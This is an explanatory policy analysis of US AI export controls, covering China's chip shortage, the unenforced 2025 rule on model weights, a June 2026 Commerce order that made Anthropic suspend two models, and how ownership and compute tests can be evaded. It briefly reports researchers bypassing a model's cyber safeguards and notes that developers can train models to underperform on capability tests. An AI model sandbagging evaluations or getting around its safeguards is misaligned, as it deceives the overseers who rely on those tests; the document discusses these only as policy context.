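Chinese developers have said that a shortage of computing power limits them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research.

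A developer might exaggerate a chip shortage to excuse a weaker model. But Chinese companies would also have reasons to play it down, since investors and officials in Beijing like to hear that American controls have failed. Their behavior also suggests the shortage is real, because few companies would pay black-market prices or train their most valuable models in a foreign data center if they had enough chips at home.

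Despite the shortage, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023, according to a January 2026 estimate by Epoch AI.

The seven-month gap does not by itself show that the controls have failed. Chinese developers might be level or ahead by now if they had been able to buy chips freely. They may also have kept up through distillation from American models, which chip controls do not prevent. And comparing the best models does not measure how many people can use them. A country short of chips may be able to train one excellent model but lack the machines to run millions of copies of it, and for an army or an economy the number of copies may matter more than a few months' difference in quality. So far, the controls may mainly have limited the scale at which China can use AI, about which outsiders have much less data.

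### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has often argued that the controls strengthen Huawei. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A Chinese developer that cannot rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei. Those sales pay for Huawei's next chip, and the developer's engineers find and fix faults in Huawei's software, which has been one of the company's main weaknesses.

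The counterargument is that Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,800, so 600,000 of them would equal about 490,000 H100s. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is right, smuggling has brought China roughly twice as much computing power as Huawei planned to produce in 2026.

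In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's chip output that year had about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected that figure to fall to about 4 percent in 2026 because Nvidia was improving its chips and expanding production faster. These forecasts are a year old, and Huawei may have done better than he expected, but its output would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's unless it was several times what he forecast.

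Huawei also relied on silicon made outside China. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the main silicon dies for Huawei's AI chips, on orders from front companies that hid the real customer. Each 910C uses two of these dies. That supply led to the presumption against unapproved chip designers, and it means that Huawei's early sales figures overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

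Selling more American chips to China might not slow Huawei down. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, even though the US government allowed the sale. The Chinese government seems willing to accept a shortage now to build up its own chip industry.

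The objection is probably weak for the next few years and stronger over a decade. Much depends on the separate controls on machines that make advanced chips. While those controls hold, Huawei has plenty of customers but too few factories to supply them. If China learned to build the machines itself, the chip controls would have given Huawei a protected market for years. The January policy is meant to reduce that risk by offering China chips about a generation behind the best. It gives Chinese developers more computing power now in exchange for reducing Huawei's sales, which Beijing can restore at any time by telling companies not to buy American chips.

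## What happened when the United States put models under export control?

The United States has twice tried to control the export of AI models themselves, and neither control lasted. BIS never enforced the first, a January 2025 rule on model weights. The second was a June 2026 letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic, which responded within hours by switching off two models worldwide. Commerce withdrew the letter's requirements 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether they were legal.

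### The 2025 rule on weights

As part of its diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. BIS thought a lower threshold would be pointless because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

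Sending these weights to any country would have required a license. BIS planned to refuse most applications, except those for 18 favored destinations: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. Israel, India and Poland were not on the list.

American companies and companies from the favored countries would rarely have had to apply for a license. An exception let them hold the weights anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries if they had certain security measures in place. The exception depended on where a company and its ultimate parent were headquartered, so this capability-based control included an ownership test. A French company with those measures could have kept the weights in Brazil without a license, but a Brazilian company would have needed one to keep them in France.

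BIS left four things out of the control:

- Open weights. Anyone could publish weights without a license. Users could also train a published model further and keep the result private, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.
- Closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download for free.
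- Online use. The rule put no new limits on people who used a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.
- Foreign employees. American developers, and those from the favored countries, did not need a license to let their own foreign staff work with the weights.

The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one meant that the threshold could rise. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would have started there instead of at 10^26. A Chinese developer could have freed some American models from the license requirement by publishing a strong enough model. This follows from BIS's reasoning, since controlling a model's weights protects little once an equally good model is freely available.

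The rule also covered weights trained abroad. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, which already applied to foreign-made chips, to model weights. It treated a data center as a factory that uses chips to produce weights. If a developer anywhere used controlled chips to train a closed model above the threshold, US export law would have applied to the weights. This would have mattered most for companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government, since a Chinese developer using smuggled chips would have been very unlikely to ask BIS for a license.

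The American subsidiary of a company from outside the favored countries might also have rented chips from an American cloud company to train such a model, then sent the weights to its parent. BIS warned cloud companies to ask such customers about their plans, because a cloud company that helped with the training could share the blame for an illegal export.

None of this was tested, because BIS abandoned the rule just before the compliance date of May 15, 2025, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation". The entry for weights stayed on the list, unenforced, for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting chips to Chinese companies. The entry was therefore still on the list when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but enforcing it would not have cut off ordinary users, because it did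 not cover online use.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, through a program called Project Glasswing.

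At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that specified exports now need a license, without making a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

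This letter was much broader. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a license to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

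The part of the letter about foreign persons inside the United States relies on the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does. The letter therefore covered some of Anthropic's staff.

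Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service may know a customer's email address and payment details, but seldom their citizenship. Checking nationality is even harder for business accounts, because one account can serve thousands of employees or send requests on behalf of another company's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

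Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" without a license. The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the terms quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense because Commerce could approve each organization that received it, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

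On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

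Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, before a broad release.
2. It will investigate serious failures of its safeguards quickly, notify the government, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
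4. It will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

It is hard to tell how much of this the government gained through the order. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. But Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it said the commitments combined existing work with new proposals.

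### Is using a model online an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines in detail. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, a BIS regulation, allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

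The regulation was a poor match for the order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But it knows of no precedent for requiring a license on that basis for every foreign person in the world, whatever the country or purpose. Such a requirement covers even a Canadian programmer drafting legal software, who has no obvious connection to Russian military intelligence.

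The emerging-technology power is a better fit, because the statute mentions notifying a single company as one form of interim control. Congress has exempted export rules from the usual duty to consult the public, so Commerce could skip that process. But this statute separately requires interagency review and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had completed those steps. Their complaint is that it had not.

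(Citing this power may have had a side effect. Because emerging technologies controlled under the same statute count as critical technology, the letter could arguably have given CFIUS power over small foreign stakes in Anthropic for 18 days.)

Even if Commerce had a valid power, it could only control exports, and whether Anthropic was exporting anything depends on exactly what the government meant to restrict. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

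The legal case for export control is easiest to make for model weights, since whoever holds them has the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when a customer uses a model, so a control on weights would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with them directly. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the application that could most undermine its purpose, because those employees may have included researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

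Whether the model's answers are exports is harder to decide. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to operate a controlled hacking tool, that answer could count as technology, and sending it abroad could be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not any particular answers, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone use. Most answers would also be unrelated to hacking.

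That leaves access to the running model, which the order restricted in practice. BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that a technology is not released merely because someone could see it. Companies have relied on the advisory opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the design or the code.

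The government's best reply is that online access can pass on some of a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. If the possibility of slow, incomplete copying does not make sharing that version a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make every conversation with a model a deemed export.

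The comparison is good but not conclusive, because it concerns only foreign persons inside the United States. Sending a controlled program abroad is still an export, even without the source code. The government's position is weaker still for Fable 5, because its users receive only answers and not a copy of the program.

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 fell under the exception for published software and information because it was on sale to the public and therefore widely available. This defense is weak if users never receive the model, since Anthropic has then not really published it. But if the government insists that every user does receive it, then Anthropic had released it to nearly anyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publication.

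Treasury's sanctions powers might not have solved the problem. They cover transactions as well as exports, and Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

### The bill and the lawsuit

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by export law. The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see it as a sign that current law does not give BIS this power. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubts about a power that an agency already has. BIS avoided the question in November, when it restricted rented computing power by controlling the chips instead of the rental.

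If the bill passed, BIS would still need to say which models count as controlled items. With 4E091 gone, it would have to do this through a new list entry or another letter.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The American company, which makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, had built Fable 5 into its products and employed programmers in Canada. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds the claim that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

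Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The firm, which represented Legion, mentions no ruling on the order. Commerce can therefore make the same argument again, and the next developer to receive a letter will have no precedent to rely on.

Legion probably had the better argument about ordinary users, given BIS's own opinions, but it might still have lost. Judges are often reluctant to overrule the executive branch on national security, and Congress has limited the usual grounds for challenging export decisions in court. An order that lasts less than three weeks can also end before a judge rules.

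### Speed and precision

The two controls were nearly opposites in design.

| | 4E091 | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Weights of closed models above a threshold | Two named models |
| Online use | No new limits | License for every foreign person |
| Developer's foreign staff | Mostly exempt | License needed; exempt for Mythos 5 after two weeks |
| Close allies | 18 favored destinations | No exemption |
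| Time to prepare | Four months | None |
| Result | Never enforced, deleted after 22 months | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The letter worked faster than any chip control could, and both models were off by midnight. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls function only where physical chokepoints exist, as they do for goods with serial numbers. That is a strong argument against trying to recover leaked weights, but it is much weaker for a closed model, because every request goes through servers that the developer runs or rents.

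There is a fair case for acting that fast. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. By his account, the order was a last resort. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the logic as stopping the deemed export first and settling the technical facts later. If the safeguards really had failed, anyone with an account could have used one of the best hacking tools in the world, and even a week of consultation would have been too long.

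It is disputed whether the safeguards had failed that badly. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic said the method revealed nothing that only its newest models could do. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the tests. It also said that the AI testing center at Commerce, the same department that had switched off the model, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

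If Anthropic is right about the other models, the order removed one source of the ability and left the others available, including a Chinese model that no US order could have shut off.

The order also targeted the wrong group for the danger it was meant to address. A failed safeguard is a problem whoever exploits it, and many hackers are American. Export law applies only to foreign persons, so Commerce could not use it to order a general recall. The recall became general because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. If the company had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the reported weakness unrepaired, while a hospital in Toronto lost access. Better identity checks would let companies apply future orders of this kind more precisely to foreign users, which would make the orders less useful against misuse.

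### Cost to allies

The letter barred everyone in Britain, Japan and Canada from using the model without a license, even though the 2025 rule would have allowed companies in those countries to receive its weights. The order made no exception for the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access weakened allies' cyber capabilities. That is plausible for the foreign organizations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems, but few of them could have grown dependent on it because the models had been out for only three days. The partners approved on June 26 were American organizations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners when Commerce lifted the controls. The European Commission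 warned that the restrictions "should not be discriminatory".

The longer-term damage is probably to foreign customers' trust in American models. A foreign government or bank that builds its defenses on one now knows that Washington can cut off access on a Friday evening. It might keep a second supplier or choose an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off, and some of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The order was too brief to show whether many customers have done so.

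American cybersecurity defenders also lost access. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

### Due process

Anthropic objected mainly to how the government had used its power. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. It also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can make safeguards that never fail.

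Critics also suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves that the motive was improper. The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little to gain from harming it. But Commerce had no public record to defend itself with, because the letter gave no reasons.

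The members of Congress asked what evidence Commerce had, whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem first, whether officials had tested rival models by the same standard, and what would get the order lifted. A developer especially needs an answer to the last question, because without one it can't know what to repair.

The letter probably changed how other companies behave. On June 26, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. The developer called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. A request is gentler than an order and can be better designed, since the company still has time to plan. But it gives a court even less to review, and after June a developer would have had good reason to think that refusing might lead to a similar letter.

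Commerce could avoid the worst of these problems and still act almost as quickly. A letter could exempt the developer's own staff and close allies from the start, as the 2025 rule largely did. It could also expire after a few weeks unless officials renewed it with written reasons. Mayer Brown also suggests that BIS could use an existing temporary category on its control list to publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know before a launch whether their model was likely to need a license, and BIS would have to apply the same test to all of them.

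## How does each regime draw its line, and how can the line be avoided?

US rules classify a company as foreign based on its owners, managers, location or staff. They classify its technology as dangerous based on chip speed, training compute or what a model can do. A company can get around most of these tests by selling a few shares, moving its headquarters, renting slightly fewer chips or training on another model's answers. The tests can also give different results, so one company can be Chinese under Treasury's rules and Singaporean under Commerce's.

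### Who counts as foreign

| Test | Where it applies | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners from an adversary country hold at least 20 percent | The TikTok law | Keep 19.9 percent, as ByteDance did |
| Companies on the Entity List hold at least 50 percent | The Affiliates Rule, now suspended | Sell shares to a company that is not on the list |
| Chinese owners hold at least 50 percent | Current outbound investment rules | Sell shares to a buyer from another country |
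| A Chinese person or company can direct management | Proposed outbound rules | Keep the influence informal |
| The company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China | Chip and data center rules | Divide the shares so that nobody is the parent |
| The principal place of business is in China | Outbound rules | Move the managers abroad (the proposal would also count the main activities) |
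| The person receiving the technology is a foreign national | Deemed exports | Gain citizenship or permanent residency in a less restricted country |

An ownership threshold is easy to apply when share registers are public, but a company that knows the threshold can arrange its ownership to fall just below it. Tests of control are harder to evade but also harder to apply, because an exporter can look up a customer's shareholders but usually can't read the private agreement that lets one of them choose the chief executive.

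The nationality test does not depend on who owns the developer. Even a wholly American-owned developer can make a deemed export to one of its own engineers. Under the test, a Chinese-born engineer who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian.

Anthropic added its own ownership test in September 2025. Its terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries in places like Singapore. The new terms exclude any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where Anthropic does not offer its products. Anthropic argued that China could force such customers to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the customers could use distillation to improve their own models.

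Anthropic's ban covers ordinary online use, which US export rules mostly don't restrict. But it only works if Anthropic finds out who owns its customers, and a customer can avoid detection by buying through a reseller. Its ownership test also differs slightly from the government's. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned would meet the 50 percent test in the outbound rules but not Anthropic's, although Anthropic could still refuse it as a company under Chinese control.

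### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, adding a Chinese company to the Entity List restricted its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm and keep buying American goods through it until BIS found that firm and listed it too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) replaced this approach with a 50 percent test that Treasury had long used for sanctions. The calculation has three parts:

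1. Stakes add up. If one listed company owns 35 percent of a foreign firm and another owns 15 percent, the firm is restricted.
2. The strictest terms apply. If the two owners face different license requirements, the firm gets the harsher ones, even if they come from the owner with 15 percent.
3. Restrictions pass down. If listed companies own half of one firm and that firm owns half of another, both are restricted, although the listed companies' share of the second firm's profits may be only a quarter.

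Exporters have to find out who owns their customers. They are strictly liable, so shipping without a required license is a violation even if they didn't know who owned the customer. If they know that a listed company holds shares in the customer but not how many, they have to find out, qualify for an exception or apply for a license. The government's screening list is no longer complete, because it leaves out companies that are restricted only through their owners.

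BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to add about 170 license applications a year. That is few for a rule with such a wide reach, perhaps because many exporters would rather drop a customer than apply for a license they expect BIS to refuse.

Holding companies can be used to evade the 50 percent line. Treasury counts an indirect stake only if it is held through a company that is itself at least half owned by sanctioned parties. If BIS reads its rule the same way, a listed company could own 49 percent of a developer directly, plus 49 percent of a holding company that owns the other 51 percent. The listed company would be entitled to about 74 percent of the developer's profits, but BIS would count only the 49 percent it owns directly.

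BIS anticipated some of this. It treats a large minority stake or shared board members as a "red flag" that requires exporters to check further, and officials can still add any affiliate to the list by name.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from November 10, 2025, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new export controls on rare earth minerals. BIS has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also linked to the truce. BIS did not consider the public comments on the original rule before the extension, leaving them for a later rulemaking. Exporters therefore have to prepare for the rule to return in January 2027 without knowing whether it will.

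### What counts as dangerous

The three technical tests apply at different times. Chip speed is known before anyone trains a model, training compute is known once the run is planned or finished, and a model's ability becomes clear only once it exists.

Chip speed is the easiest criterion to verify, because the manufacturer publishes it and a laboratory can measure it. Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limits, which was legal and easy to see.

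Training compute is in the developer's own records. Outsiders can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training data. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the estimate counts only those weights. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek published both numbers, but a developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could keep them secret.

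A model's ability is the criterion closest to what governments care about, but it is also the hardest to write into a rule, because testers have to know how to elicit it and developers can train a model to do badly on a test. The June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on what its models could reportedly do, and the dispute over that evidence was still unsettled when the order ended.

### One company, every test

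Kestrel is an invented AI developer, incorporated and managed in Singapore. Two unrelated Chinese companies, both on the Entity List, hold 30 percent and 25 percent of its shares. Kestrel rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, and has used them to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 operations, which takes about 146 days at 40 percent utilization.

The table shows how each rule treats Kestrel, then what changes if one shareholder sells six percentage points of ownership to a buyer outside China. The last column assumes that there is no sale and that a model is made by distillation with 5 × 10^22 operations, a hundredth of the original total.

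| Rule | Kestrel as described | After the sale | With a distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule, if in force | Restricted | Not restricted, but a red flag | Restricted |
| Current outbound rules | American investors must give notice | Probably no restriction | Probably no restriction |
| Proposed outbound rules | Investment banned | Depends on who can direct management | Investment banned |
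| Limit on rented computing power | Probably no license needed | No change | No change |
| TikTok law's ownership test | Met, but relevant only to covered apps | Still met | Still met |
| Repealed control on weights (4E091) | Model far below 10^26 | No change | No change |
| Anthropic's terms | Barred as a customer | Below the 50 percent limit | Barred as a customer |

The limit on rented chips probably doesn't apply to Kestrel, although its cluster is about a third over the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The limit depends on where the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent are. Kestrel's headquarters is in Singapore, and it probably has no parent because neither Chinese shareholder has a majority, though BIS could argue that a 30 percent shareholder with special rights is a parent. If the two shareholders belonged to the same Chinese group, the limit would probably apply.

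So a company mostly owned by blacklisted firms can probably rent these chips without triggering the limit, while the data center would need a license to rent them to an independent startup in Shanghai. BIS might still be able to object when the chips are first shipped to Malaysia, because a data center without an American parent now needs a license to import them. It would not have that opportunity if the chips were already there.

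Bringing back the Affiliates Rule would fix only part of this. It would make it hard for Kestrel to buy American chips, but a customer that rents them online doesn't receive any exported goods and may not count as a party to the export. Even if BIS closed that gap, Kestrel could give up 242 chips, stay under the limit and finish the same training run in 193 days, a delay of less than seven weeks.

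Under the current outbound rules, Kestrel counts as Chinese because Chinese companies own 55 percent of it. Its model falls between the thresholds for notice (10^23 operations) and a ban (10^25). The stricter treatment of companies on the Entity List doesn't apply, because only Kestrel's shareholders are listed.

### Selling six points

The sale cuts the two listed companies' combined stake from 55 to 49 percent, whichever of them sells. If the buyer is a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List, Kestrel falls outside the Affiliates Rule but still counts as Chinese under the outbound rules and Anthropic's terms. If the buyer is Japanese, for example, Kestrel passes all three ownership tests.

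The listed companies might lose very little by selling. If Kestrel is worth $1 billion, six percentage points are worth $60 million, and the sellers could find a friendly buyer or keep their influence by contract. Treasury's proposed test of "control or direction" is meant to cover such contracts. The current rules also count board votes separately from shares, so selling shares would not help if Chinese owners kept half of the board's votes.

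After the sale, Kestrel would still meet one threshold if both shareholders belonged to the Chinese state. It would remain exactly 49 percent state-owned, which is enough to require a filing with CFIUS before it buys a quarter of a sensitive American company. To avoid that requirement, the shareholders would have to sell slightly more.

### Distilling the model

Distillation doesn't change who owns Kestrel, so the pure ownership tests give the same answers. The result changes under the current outbound rules. At 5 × 10^22 operations, the model is below the notice threshold, so an American could invest without telling Treasury unless Kestrel intended the model for one of the listed uses, such as cybersecurity. The training would take about a day and a half on Kestrel's 1,000 chips.

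That answer depends on whose compute counts. Someone else trained the teacher model, and the student is often built from someone else's open-weight model. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with worked answers, written mostly by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or roughly 10^19 operations. The resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics.

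Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the original model. A Chinese company selling the new model would be well above the notice threshold if those operations count, and about 10,000 times below it if they don't. The current rule is unclear on whether they count, or whether the compute used to train a teacher model does.

### Does training compute still track ability?

More training compute usually gives a better model within a family trained by similar methods, but it has become a poor way to compare models made several years apart or by different methods.

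Better training methods are one reason a compute threshold can miss a capable model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate has continued, a model that took 10^25 operations when the outbound rules began in January 2025 would take about 1.4 × 10^24 now. An investment in its developer would then require only notification, although the model would be just as capable.

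That rate may be too high for small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested many of the improvements made since 2012 and found that most of the gains came from a few changes that help much more at large scale. Small developers would then benefit less from better methods than the average rate suggests, and a threshold aimed at them would take longer to go out of date.

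Recent models suggest that the problem is nonetheless serious. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, an online forum discussion, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two strong Chinese models of 2025, each used about 3 × 10^24 operations in the main training stage. Both are below the threshold for a ban. Kestrel's model used more compute than either.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, points out that laws in California and New York use 10^26 to define a frontier model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for international agreements that would rely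 on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

A few days earlier, David Sacks had objected to a proposed federal safety threshold of 10^25 operations. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put it at about a hundredth of what leading models use and warned that it would burden smaller companies. McCandlish's statement implies that the threshold is much closer to the frontier than that. But Sacks has a point about the burden on smaller companies, because a threshold low enough to cover every strong model will also cover many weak ones. A run of 10^25 operations takes about seven million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, which a well-funded startup can afford.

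Reinforcement learning is a second reason. It follows the main training stage, pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text. During reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems and the developer rewards good answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers turned to reinforcement learning as the growth of pretraining slowed, and credits it with OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5.

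In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page with entries added over several years, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) found that OpenAI's rate of improvement on a combined score from many benchmarks roughly doubled in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The blogger suspects reinforcement learning explains both increases. If so, a compute threshold set before a developer changes its training in this way will underestimate the capability of its later models.

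A model can also improve without more training if it reasons for longer before answering. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped, and its score on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 50 to 57 percent. The extra compute was used to run the model, so it would not count toward a training threshold. Limits on chips do restrict this kind of improvement, because longer answers need more machine time.

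机器之心 reports that Anthropic still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. This supports controls on the total number of chips a developer can get, but gives much weaker support to rules based on the size of a single training run.

### OpenAI's alternative, and Anthropic's reply

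In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by a different measure, how well they predict text, and published OpenAI's own figures (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The proposal concerned how fast American companies should advance, but export officials would also be interested in a measure of ability that works before a model's release.

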